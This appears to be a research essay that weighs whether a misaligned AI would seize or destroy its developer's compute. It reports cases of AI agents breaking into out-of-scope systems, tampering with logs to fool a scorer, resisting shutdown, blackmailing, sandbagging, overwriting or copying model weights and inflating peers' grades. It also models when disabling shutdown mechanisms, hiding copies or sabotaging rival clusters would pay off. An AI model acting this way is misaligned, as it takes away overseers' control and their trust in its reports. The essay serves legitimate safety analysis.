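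The group's project fits better, because the agents preserved shared knowledge about how to pass the test, and it didn't matter much which agent held it. When PHASEONE10841 met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it sent over its notes and reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research". Agents also kept backups of their notes on the board in case their machines were reset. In their reasoning, they often wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective".

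The agents may also have been cooperating out of habit rather than trying to preserve anything. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks they carried this behavior over to situations where the tool wasn't available. An agent that has learned that cooperation is rewarded may help whoever asks, without any view on what should survive.

Under either of the last two explanations, ending a single run is a weak deterrent. Step 4 assumes that the AI has something to lose from a shutdown, but some of these agents were willing to end their own runs for a little information. They would presumably have minded more if they had lost the board or the chance of anyone passing the test. The sacrifices are also relevant to step 1, which requires goals that reach beyond the AI's current task. These agents worked to help other agents succeed at their tasks,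 and for results that would arrive after their own runs had ended. Their goals therefore reached beyond their current tasks, but only by a few days and only to more tasks of the same kind.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their reasoning for joining the attack on Hugging Face. All 100 joined at the busiest time, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An attacker could give several reasons.

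| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main goal seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting in detail, but it agrees with what they saw elsewhere in the transcripts.

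The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials matter most for the instrumental case. Many of the attackers had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something useful and share it, and one reasoned that getting "generic capabilities" could be good for its peers. The agents went after resources before they knew what they would use them for, because such resources tend to be useful, which is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. This is much better evidence for step 2 than the mining at Alibaba, where nobody knows what the coins were for.

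The agents still sought the resources for a short-term purpose, to get a passing score. The Claude model that ran out of credit and switched to a free AI service showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, but the evidence still suggests that the motive was to pass the test, not to gain long-term power.

The way the agents hid their actions also suggests that they weren't planning to hold on to OpenAI's cluster for months, since an AI with that plan would have had to worry a great deal about people. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Wherever the investigators could see a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. The agents also tried to get around automatic security checks that blocked their next step, but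 they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. The investigators can't rule out that they missed more careful deception, especially since AI agents did most of the searching.

OpenAI's review of the model's training suggests where the behaviour came from. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not look at. It found a way to reach the hidden original, submitted an exact copy and got a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed off-limits systems more often as training continued. More serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as passing on data they weren't meant to share, also became more frequent.

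This resembles the hypothetical case that Stix and colleagues described a year earlier. OpenAI's figures support the first half of that case, where training rewards an AI for getting around rules. They don't show that getting around rules has become a goal in itself, which the model would pursue even when no task called for it.

The incident is also an easy case for the claim that an AI would rather use compute than wreck it. An agent looking for clues about a scorer gains nothing from a wrecked server or from being shut out of a working one, and the same is true of the AI that calculates pi. No agent in either report seems to have preferred that nobody have the machines, so the incident doesn't show what an agent with that preference would do.

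It is equally weak evidence about whether an AI would wait for a better opportunity. These agents had fixed budgets and would stop running within days, so they had no better opportunity to wait for. An AI with longer-term goals might leave the same servers alone and wait.

In the simplest version of the instrumental case, an AI seizes processors to run more copies of itself. The agents in these incidents also differed from that AI in what they took. Only ROME is known to have taken processors for their processing power. OpenAI's agents mostly sought credentials, storage, internet access and information. They also tried to interfere with the evaluations that OpenAI uses to learn how capable its models are, which are part of its research pipeline. They did this to pass, and the reports contain no sign that they were trying to influence a successor. But a developer that believes a false test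 score may still make worse decisions about its next model.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Politicians and journalists have described these agents as rogue. One objection to this label is that people had told the agents to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that would have stopped them from hacking anything else. Facts in OpenAI's report support this objection. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products, the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds, or the second model that can review risky actions beforehand. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the product's usual software and instructions cut the tendency to break into off-limits systems to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from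 other agents coincided.

Wijk and colleagues agree that the filters were off and think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But turning them off did not give the agents permission to attack Hugging Face. Under the test instructions, an agent was to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. The agents understood this. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Another agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

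A few agents held back, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. None reported it to a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered reporting it. Some of those thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The objection is stronger on the question of whose instructions the agents thought they were following. After finding the board, they received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have taken for legitimate orders. Some treated the board as an authority. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. These agents could evidently follow rules and respect a refusal, even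 while using a sandbox they had broken into.

The events also don't fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, which requires agents to be running without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI's staff had started these runs and knew they were under way, but didn't know what most of the agents were doing. The attack faded when the coordinators' runs ended on 12 July, and neither report describes an agent that kept running after its run was over. "Commandeering" describes the incident better, since the agents used machines for purposes nobody had approved and mostly kept those machines working. It also avoids suggesting that the agents had turned against OpenAI, when most of them were trying to score well on OpenAI's own test.

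## Destroying one part to keep the rest

An AI could take over a cluster and still destroy parts of it, a possibility the comparison has so far left out. Some parts exist to stop the AI or to let people see what it is doing, and an AI that wants the processors has little use for them. It could break them, much as a squatter who wants a house may still break the lock. This is selective destruction, which means disabling or erasing one part of the infrastructure to keep or control the rest.

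If R is zero, commandeering is worth pH. Suppose that breaking a part changes the chance of success to p′ and the value of what remains to H′. Breaking it then pays when

p′H′ > pH

If H is 100 and p is 5%, commandeering is worth 5. If disabling a shutdown mechanism raises p to 8% and has no downside for the AI, commandeering is worth 8. If deleting a file alerts the staff and lowers p to 3%, commandeering is worth only 3, even if the AI had no use for the file.

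### What an AI might want to break

Disabling a shutdown mechanism could give the AI more time. The AI would lose almost nothing, and people might not notice until they tested or needed the mechanism. But the gain may be small, because developers usually have other ways to stop an AI, such as cancelling its credentials or cutting the power. Suppose there are four ways, and each independently works nine times out of ten. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If the AI disables one, its chance of avoiding shutdown rises to 1 in 1,000, which is still very low.

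People often don't stop a harmful AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, the analysis found no instance of anyone stopping the system. When someone was in a position to stop an agent but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means. An AI whose developer lacked those means would have no stop mechanism to disable.

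Deleting records could delay discovery or make it harder to trace the damage to the AI. But engineers use the same records to repair faults, so deleting them would also hurt an AI that depends on those repairs. Deletion would leave a visible gap, and if the developer keeps copies on another system, that system may also record the deletion. Altering a record is therefore often safer for the AI than erasing it. The OpenAI agents that tampered with records of their own actions in July 2026 were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an AI would do to hide from people.

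An AI that wants its goals to outlast it also has a reason to attack the weights of a successor with different goals. Deleting them would achieve little if the developer has a backup, since someone would notice the missing file and restore it. Replacing them with its own weights could achieve more, because the developer might then deploy the old model believing it to be the new one. The developer would probably discover the swap when the "new" model scored no better than the old one. And if the successor would in fact have shared its goals, the AI would have destroyed a more capable ally.

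### Overwriting a successor

Apollo Research created this situation in tests it published in December 2024. Each model received a goal and then came across information suggesting that its developers wanted something else. In one test, the developers planned to replace the model, and some models overwrote the successor's weights with what they took to be their own. Across all its tests, Apollo reported that five models schemed, meaning they covertly pursued goals their developers didn't share: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

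A model that does this erases one file and leaves the server running, as selective destruction predicts. But the researchers had supplied the goal, and in strong terms. In one prompt, they told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters". They therefore assumed step 1 of the instrumental case and tested whether a model with such a goal would work out the remaining steps.

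Tests of newer models don't show a steady trend. In a later round, Apollo Research found that more capable models schemed more on average, with or without a strongly worded goal, but schemed less on some tasks. When it tested Claude 4, it found hidden notes to future instances of the model, which suggests another way for a model to influence what comes after it. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, though it sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes joint work with Apollo that found covert actions in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These actions involved withholding or distorting information, which is much less drastic than overwriting a rival.

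A March 2026 study closer to the original question put agents in four realistic settings where they could protect themselves, acquire resources or keep their goals from changing. According to Elstner's summary, the agents almost never schemed without special prompting. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could push the rates very high, but text from real products' instructions rarely did. The behaviour was also fragile, and in one case removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%.

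### Scheming or following instructions

A criticism from the UK AI Security Institute helps in interpreting these results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimp's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

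Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research has repeated several of these mistakes. It relies too much on striking anecdotes and often lacks control conditions. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming, and they describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do things when simpler explanations remain possible. A language model can play many roles, and playing one convincingly doesn't reveal a real motive, just as an actor who plays a gangster hasn't revealed a wish to hurt people.

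They also think that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look worse than it is. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better may waver between the two. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down faces the same kind of conflict, but people cite only the shutdown experiment as evidence of existential risk.

They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases. Their criticism affects some steps of the instrumental case more than others. If a model overwrites its successor because its instructions put one goal above everything else, the test provides little evidence about the goals models have by themselves. It still suggests that a model with such a goal can recognise which file stands in its way, whoever supplied the goal.

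### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiments are structured much like the dessert example. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A run counted as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. Perez reports over 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

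Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction made clear that an unfinished task was no excuse, and dropped to 2% when shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's article on Palisade's work, *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, instead reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, which may explain the difference. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that Palisade later saw some resistance in a robot, which instructions to allow shutdown reduced but did not eliminate.

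At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the experiment to find out why models resisted. They tried several versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the maths, with no instruction to comply | 7% |
| Instruction beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
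| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same clear instruction, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model had finished the maths | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because any action other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

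Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation that it was confused about priorities. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the earlier instruction, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test offers little evidence of an innate survival drive, though they allow that models may have a mild preference for surviving.

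Full compliance in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, by a standard rule of thumb for independent trials. At that rate, if a developer asked 100,000 agents to stop, about 300 could still resist. A model that complies with a clear shutdown instruction may also behave worse in situations its instructions don't cover.

One reader of the post argued that the behavior was an example of instrumental convergence, because the model inferred that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but gave priority to explicit instructions once it had them. In his view, models needn't keep a goal of survival from one task to the next, because each copy can work out again that staying on is useful. One of the researchers replied that the behavior showed only a narrow form of instrumental convergence, tied to the task a user had just assigned. He thought it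 mattered a great deal whether people could control a model's goals through instructions, because if so, they could add rules that override the task.

The instrumental case needs only the narrow form to predict selective destruction. A model that interferes with a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, then complies once it has finished, behaves as the inequality predicts, because it has nothing more to gain after the last problem. But a model that does whatever its instructions seem to emphasise would produce the same results, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

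Another reader pointed to an experiment by Anthropic that fits neither explanation well. In the original version, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic also tested models with no assigned goal and told them that their replacement shared their goals exactly. An AI that wanted only its goals achieved would have little reason to object, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Some distrusted the claim about the replacement, as an instrumental reasoner might well do. Others immediately made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical" or invented rules that allowed self-preservation. Anthropic didn't know how much of this came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Summerfield and colleagues add that the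 scenario had closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

### Protecting other models

In most of the experiments so far, the model's own task or survival was at stake. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether eight models would also protect another model. The eight were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models with freely available weights (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

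The model under test had to assess a second model, its "peer", or manage files on a server that held the peer's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the peer would be shut down, and nobody asked it to protect the peer. In one of the six scenarios, it had to grade the peer's work from A to C. The work deserved a C, which would trigger the shutdown. The model could learn from its files or memory how well it had worked with the peer before. A good partner had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a middling one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1.

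Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all eight models tested protected a peer model in some way, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying weights elsewhere or behaving better when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Having a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had a peer and in 1% when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the task and called the shutdown unethical.

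Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned goal, which answers one of the main objections to the Apollo tests. Her team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently. But the scenarios were still fictional, and a file that scores a colleague's trustworthiness gives the model a strong hint about the kind of story it has been placed in.

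An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It mostly confirmed that models protect good partners more than bad ones, but it did not confirm how often they do so. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the 99.7% figure may describe a version of the model that users can no longer access.

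The replication also added the kind of control condition that *Lessons from a Chimp* asks for, replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. In the four models tested this way, rates of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the human and AI conditions. That counts against the idea that the models were loyal to other AIs, and makes a general reluctance to harm a colleague more plausible. Song's team lists an overgeneralised idea of harm, role-play, imitation of training data and a genuine motive to preserve the peer as possible explanations.

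In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to show more of the behaviour, though one might expect the opposite if it came from careful strategy. Greater reasoning effort increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. However, in 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification, so the models weren't simply making mistakes.

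The main difficulty these experiments pose for the instrumental case is that the peer's survival didn't help the model with its assigned task. Models destroyed another model's weights in Apollo's test, but saved a peer's weights in these experiments. Instrumental reasoning can explain both, since a successor was a threat and a trusted partner might be useful later. It is harder to explain why models also protected, to some extent, partners they knew to be uncooperative.

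### Tests closer to ordinary work

Google DeepMind has tried to make its tests less dramatic. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated workplace scenarios, and in up to 8% when the AI system running the test was trying to provoke them. Role-play and excessive eagerness to reach a goal explained much of the misbehaviour. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%.

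DeepMind also built tests from real code used in its own alignment research. In one, the model reviews a set of changes that includes an upgrade to a monitor that looks for scheming. A model that wanted to avoid exposure would have a reason to find an excuse for undoing the upgrade that a model just doing its job would not. This is a better test of whether an AI would break what could expose it than a story with a villainous supervisor, because nothing in the instructions suggests sabotage. DeepMind concludes overall that current Gemini models don't appear to be coherently misaligned, though prompts can get them to scheme in sophisticated ways. The company was assessing its own products, so outside replication would be useful.

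*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the factors separately across 400 scenarios and five agents. Assigning a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, had the largest effect and sharply increased scheming in every model. Monitoring had mixed effects, and several models schemed more when they knew that only their actions were being monitored. The study kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, so its rates don't show how often agents scheme in ordinary use. Comparisons between conditions are more informative and, like most of the earlier work, indicate that the goal matters a great deal.

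### What the claim should predict

The claim that a misaligned AI would take over its developer's compute rather than destroy it is more accurate if it allows for partial destruction, since the AI would preserve whatever serves its goals but might destroy parts that get in the way. A cluster that runs normally could therefore have a broken shutdown mechanism, an altered log or a file containing the wrong model's weights.

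This version is easier to defend but also easier to abuse, because after any act of destruction someone can say the broken part must not have served the AI. To make a testable prediction, they have to say beforehand what the AI wants and for how long. For instance, an AI that wants to run its own research on the cluster for a year should spare the cooling system, the software that assigns jobs to chips and at least one copy of its own weights. If it wiped the job software with no prospect of restoring it, either the prediction was wrong or the AI wanted something else.

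## When destroying the compute would serve the AI better

Destroying the compute serves the AI better than commandeering it when q(N − R) is greater than p(H − R). Here p is the AI's chance of seizing the machines, q is its chance of wrecking them for good, and H, N and R are how much the AI values holding the compute, nobody having it, and being stopped. If H is 100, R is 0, p is 5% and q is 50%, trying to commandeer the machines is worth 5 to the AI. Trying to destroy them is worth only 1 if N is 2, but 10 if N is 20, so the AI does better by destroying them in the second case.

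The break-even point is N = 10. If destroying the machines is ten times easier than seizing them, the AI breaks even when it would gain a tenth as much from destroying them as from using them.

### Denying the compute to the developer

Denial means destroying a resource so that someone else can't use it. An AI has a reason for denial if it can't hold the compute itself and expects the developer to use it against the AI's goals, either by retraining the AI or by building a successor with different goals. R then falls below zero. If the AI would lose 2 units of value a year for ten years because of an opposed successor, R is −20.

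| Situation | H | N | R | Commandeer: p(H − R) | Destroy: q(N − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being stopped costs nothing further | 100 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| The developer would build an opposed successor | 100 | 2 | −20 | 6 | 11 |
| Same, but the damage only delays it by 18 months | 100 | −17 | −20 | 6 | 1.5 |

Carlsmith briefly states the idea in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He discusses an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it in their own room. Ramps don't directly help the hiders, but Carlsmith points out that the hiders still have an incentive to lock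 them away or remove them from the environment, because their opponents can use them. He adds that the same dynamic could arise between people and AIs.

The hiders he describes controlled the ramp rather than destroying it. Locking it took one action and lasted for the rest of the game, whereas an AI that seizes a cluster has to keep people from taking it back for as long as it needs the machines. Destroying the compute to keep it from people is more attractive when control is that hard to maintain.

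An AI could have a motive to destroy compute even if it doesn't dislike its developer. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear more capable AIs as people do. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the first one's hardware and resists when the first one tries to switch it off. Salib expects AIs to avoid improving themselves if they learn to recognise this danger before they learn how to give a more capable system the goals they intend. He predicts that progress will pause for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs get their way.

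He finds this reassuring because it makes runaway self-improvement less likely. But an AI that fears its successors also has a reason to stop the developer from building them, and it could try to do so by destroying the developer's compute.

The problem with this plan is that the developer can rebuild its compute. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, a developer that lost 90% of its compute would regain its old level in about 18 months, and one that lost half would need less than six. If it had backups of its weights and code, it could then resume work on the successor. In the last row of the table, the opposed successor arrives 18 months late, so the AI avoids 3 of the 20 it stood to lose, and destroying the compute is worth far less than commandeering it.

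A deadline can reverse the result again. If the developer plans to retrain the AI tomorrow, its chance of seizing the cluster in time might fall from 5% to 1%. Commandeering is then worth 1.2, slightly less than the 1.5 from a temporary delay, and waiting is worth almost nothing.

Current models show few signs of this motive. The models that overwrote a successor's weights in Apollo Research's tests had been told to pursue a goal at all costs, and those in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests complied with a clear instruction even when a newer model was going to replace them. METR's November study also found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would be surprising if the models feared the next version. Models that did fear it might hide this, but they would have to do so while helping to build it.

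### Does stopping the developer require destroying anything?

In the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the denial argument to the developer. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would stop other projects, "as well as the developer that created it", from making powerful AIs that could compete with it. A competitor might destroy it or force it to share the universe's resources. They call stopping competitors an urgent goal with a deadline the AI doesn't control, which could push a young AI into acting too early.

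Their argument gives the AI a reason to prevent competitors, but controlling the compute would do this at least as well as destroying it. If the AI decides what runs on the cluster, the developer can't train a competitor there, and the AI can use the machines itself. According to the same resources, the AI would want much more powerful computers and its own research infrastructure, and until people could no longer interfere, it would avoid anything they could detect and respond to. Destroying the cluster would be about as easy to detect as anything the AI could do.

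Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an alternative to prevention, in which the AI gains such a large advantage that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. An AI in that position could leave the developer's machines alone.

Destruction fits their argument best in the case of the young AI with a deadline. It can't yet control the cluster, it expects a competitor soon, and a delay might give it enough time to become strong elsewhere. Even then, the AI has easier ways to delay a competitor than destroying every machine, such as replacing the successor's weights.

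The argument is also weaker for an AI with modest goals. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that at least some of the AI's preferences are open-ended, so that more resources always help. An AI that only wants to finish a particular proof loses little if another superintelligence takes most of the universe after the proof is finished.

### When the AI has a copy elsewhere

An AI that runs only on its developer's cluster would destroy itself by destroying the machines. A copy on outside hardware would survive, and *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page in the book's online resources, warns that such a copy could exist before the developer knows anything is wrong. The AI might already be running in a data centre abroad, or have learned how to run smaller versions of itself on stolen computers.

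With a copy safely outside, the developer's machines look more like a rival's. They can help people search for the copy and train models to compete with it. Suppose the AI values holding the developer's compute at 100, having a copy outside with the developer's compute gone at 40, and having a copy outside with the developer still at work at 10. With the same chances of success as before:

p(H − R) = 0.05 × (100 − 10) = 4.5

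q(N − R) = 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 15

Destroying now wins easily. But the AI could also do nothing and keep the 10, and an attack may put the copy in danger. Say that the copy has an 80% chance of surviving if nobody is looking for it and a 30% chance if the attack sets off a worldwide search. Every outcome after an attack is then worth three-eighths as much as before:

(0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10) × 3/8 ≈ 9.4

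That is slightly less than the AI gets by leaving the machines alone. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect secrecy to matter. In their account, the AI hides copies where nobody would look, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert, then builds its own factories and defences, and conceals all of this until people can no longer threaten it. By then it could probably take the developer's machines instead of wrecking them.

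The copy needs hardware too. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years and notes that replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers in different parts of the world. An AI that wrecked one company's data centre would leave that supply chain intact. If it also attacked the chip factories or the people who run them, its copy would eventually run out of working chips, unless it could first do all the work of making them itself.

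A copy is also worth less to some AIs than to others. Salib describes an AI that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it builds a second AI with the same rule, the second gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel. An AI with a goal like this would gain nothing if its copy outlived it.

The reports on OpenAI's agents describe no attempt to save their own weights, and the models that copied a peer's weights did so in fictional scenarios. Models with freely available weights, however, can have copies outside their developer's control from the day they are released. Thousands of people may be running DeepSeek V4 Pro on machines that DeepSeek can't switch off. If that model had its own goals and wanted something with those goals to survive, it would lose little by destroying its developer's cluster.

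### Rival developers' machines

An AI gives up much less by attacking a company it doesn't depend on. It doesn't run on that company's machines, has no permissions there to lose, and probably has little chance of ever controlling them. H matters less in the comparison, and almost the only downside of an attack is the risk that people trace it back to the AI.

Suppose the AI's present position at its own developer is worth 30, and the destruction of a rival's cluster would be worth 10. An attack has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading investigators to the AI, which would then lose its position:

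- Expected gain: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Expected loss: 0.1 × 30 = 3

On balance, the attack would benefit the AI. An attack on its own developer's cluster with the same chance of success would risk destroying machines the AI needs. From that destruction alone, the AI would lose 0.5 × 30 = 15 on average, even if nobody learned who did it.

This calculation leaves out the benefit to the AI's own developer. If a rival falls behind, that developer gets further ahead, and its next model may be the competitor the AI was worried about. Attacking rivals therefore makes more sense for an AI that expects to influence its developer's later models, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, than for one that expects its developer to replace it with a model opposed to it. Rival developers may also rent from the same cloud company, so an attack on one developer's machines could disrupt another's or lead to stricter security for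 both.

The rival's AI might also be a partner. Salib thinks AIs that fear more capable systems could agree to hold progress back, and he cites work in game theory suggesting that AIs can solve such collective problems more easily than people can. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once a group of superintelligences had divided up the available resources, its members wouldn't want to share them with newcomers. On their view, a coalition would have the same reason as a single AI to stop the remaining developers.

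The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into another company's clusters and gain administrator rights there. The agents were looking for information about a test, so the attack isn't evidence that they want to hold anyone back.

### Goals that destruction serves directly

In the cases so far, the AI destroys compute for the sake of something else. Some final goals would make the destruction valuable in itself, or nearly so.

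An AI might want to end AI development, perhaps because its training taught it that advanced AI is dangerous to people. Destroying its developer's cluster would leave most of the world's AI compute intact. Suppose destroying the cluster would be worth 5 to this AI, and holding it would be worth 60 because the AI could use it to hinder everyone else. After accounting for each plan's chance of success, commandeering has the higher expected value, 3 against 2.5. So even an AI that wants all the chips gone eventually has the usual reasons to acquire resources, since it would have to stay hidden and powerful until it reached the last ones.

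An AI could also want to stop existing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* how easily this could happen in theory. They study an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. They prove that, for such an agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

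Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it can. Suppose an agent expects ten more steps with an average reward of 0.6. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so it seeks death at the first opportunity. Martin and colleagues warn that real systems may behave differently, since no computer could run the agents in their proofs.

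Some researchers think developers should create this preference on purpose. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The developer puts obstacles in its way and removes them once it has done useful work. If the AI becomes capable enough to get past the obstacles itself, it shuts itself down, which also warns the developer. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a similar design with two nested enclosures. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the AI out, and there is a simple off switch just outside it.

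An AI that wants to stop running seems to be the clearest exception to the instrumental case, but it doesn't need to destroy the cluster to do that. Thorstad explains that Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button also implies that an agent will reliably press the button if it expects to do better when the button is pressed. Pressing a button is quicker than destroying a data centre, and destroying it would achieve nothing more for the AI once it has stopped.

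The danger comes from versions of the goal that a button doesn't satisfy:

- An AI without access to a button may cause trouble until people stop it. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that one able to hack might try to annoy or scare people into shutting it down. Step 4 of the instrumental case then works backwards, because a harsh response to destruction is what the AI wants.
- An AI that considers itself identical to all its copies may try to erase every one of them. In the worst version that Goldstein and Robinson discuss, it tries to destroy the whole world to make sure.
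- An AI that wants to be certain it will stay off may first launch other AIs to guard against its return. Conitzer raises this possibility, and those AIs would need working compute.
- An AI that has accidentally learned to maximise the number of times it shuts down needs someone to keep turning it back on. It would therefore want the cluster in good repair.

Training could also fail to give the AI the goal of shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives some credit for each step towards shutdown and comes to value the steps themselves. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. And as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes, a shutdown-seeking AI that can shut down too easily does so instead of performing useful tasks, which gives it little commercial appeal.

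Nothing in the shutdown experiments suggests that current models have such a goal. They either resisted shutdown or complied with it, and complying doesn't show that they wanted it. The OpenAI agents that sacrificed their own runs did so to get information that could help others pass a test. Conitzer also imagines a shutdown-seeking AI helping similar AIs to shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it. The models in the peer experiments instead protected each other from shutdown.

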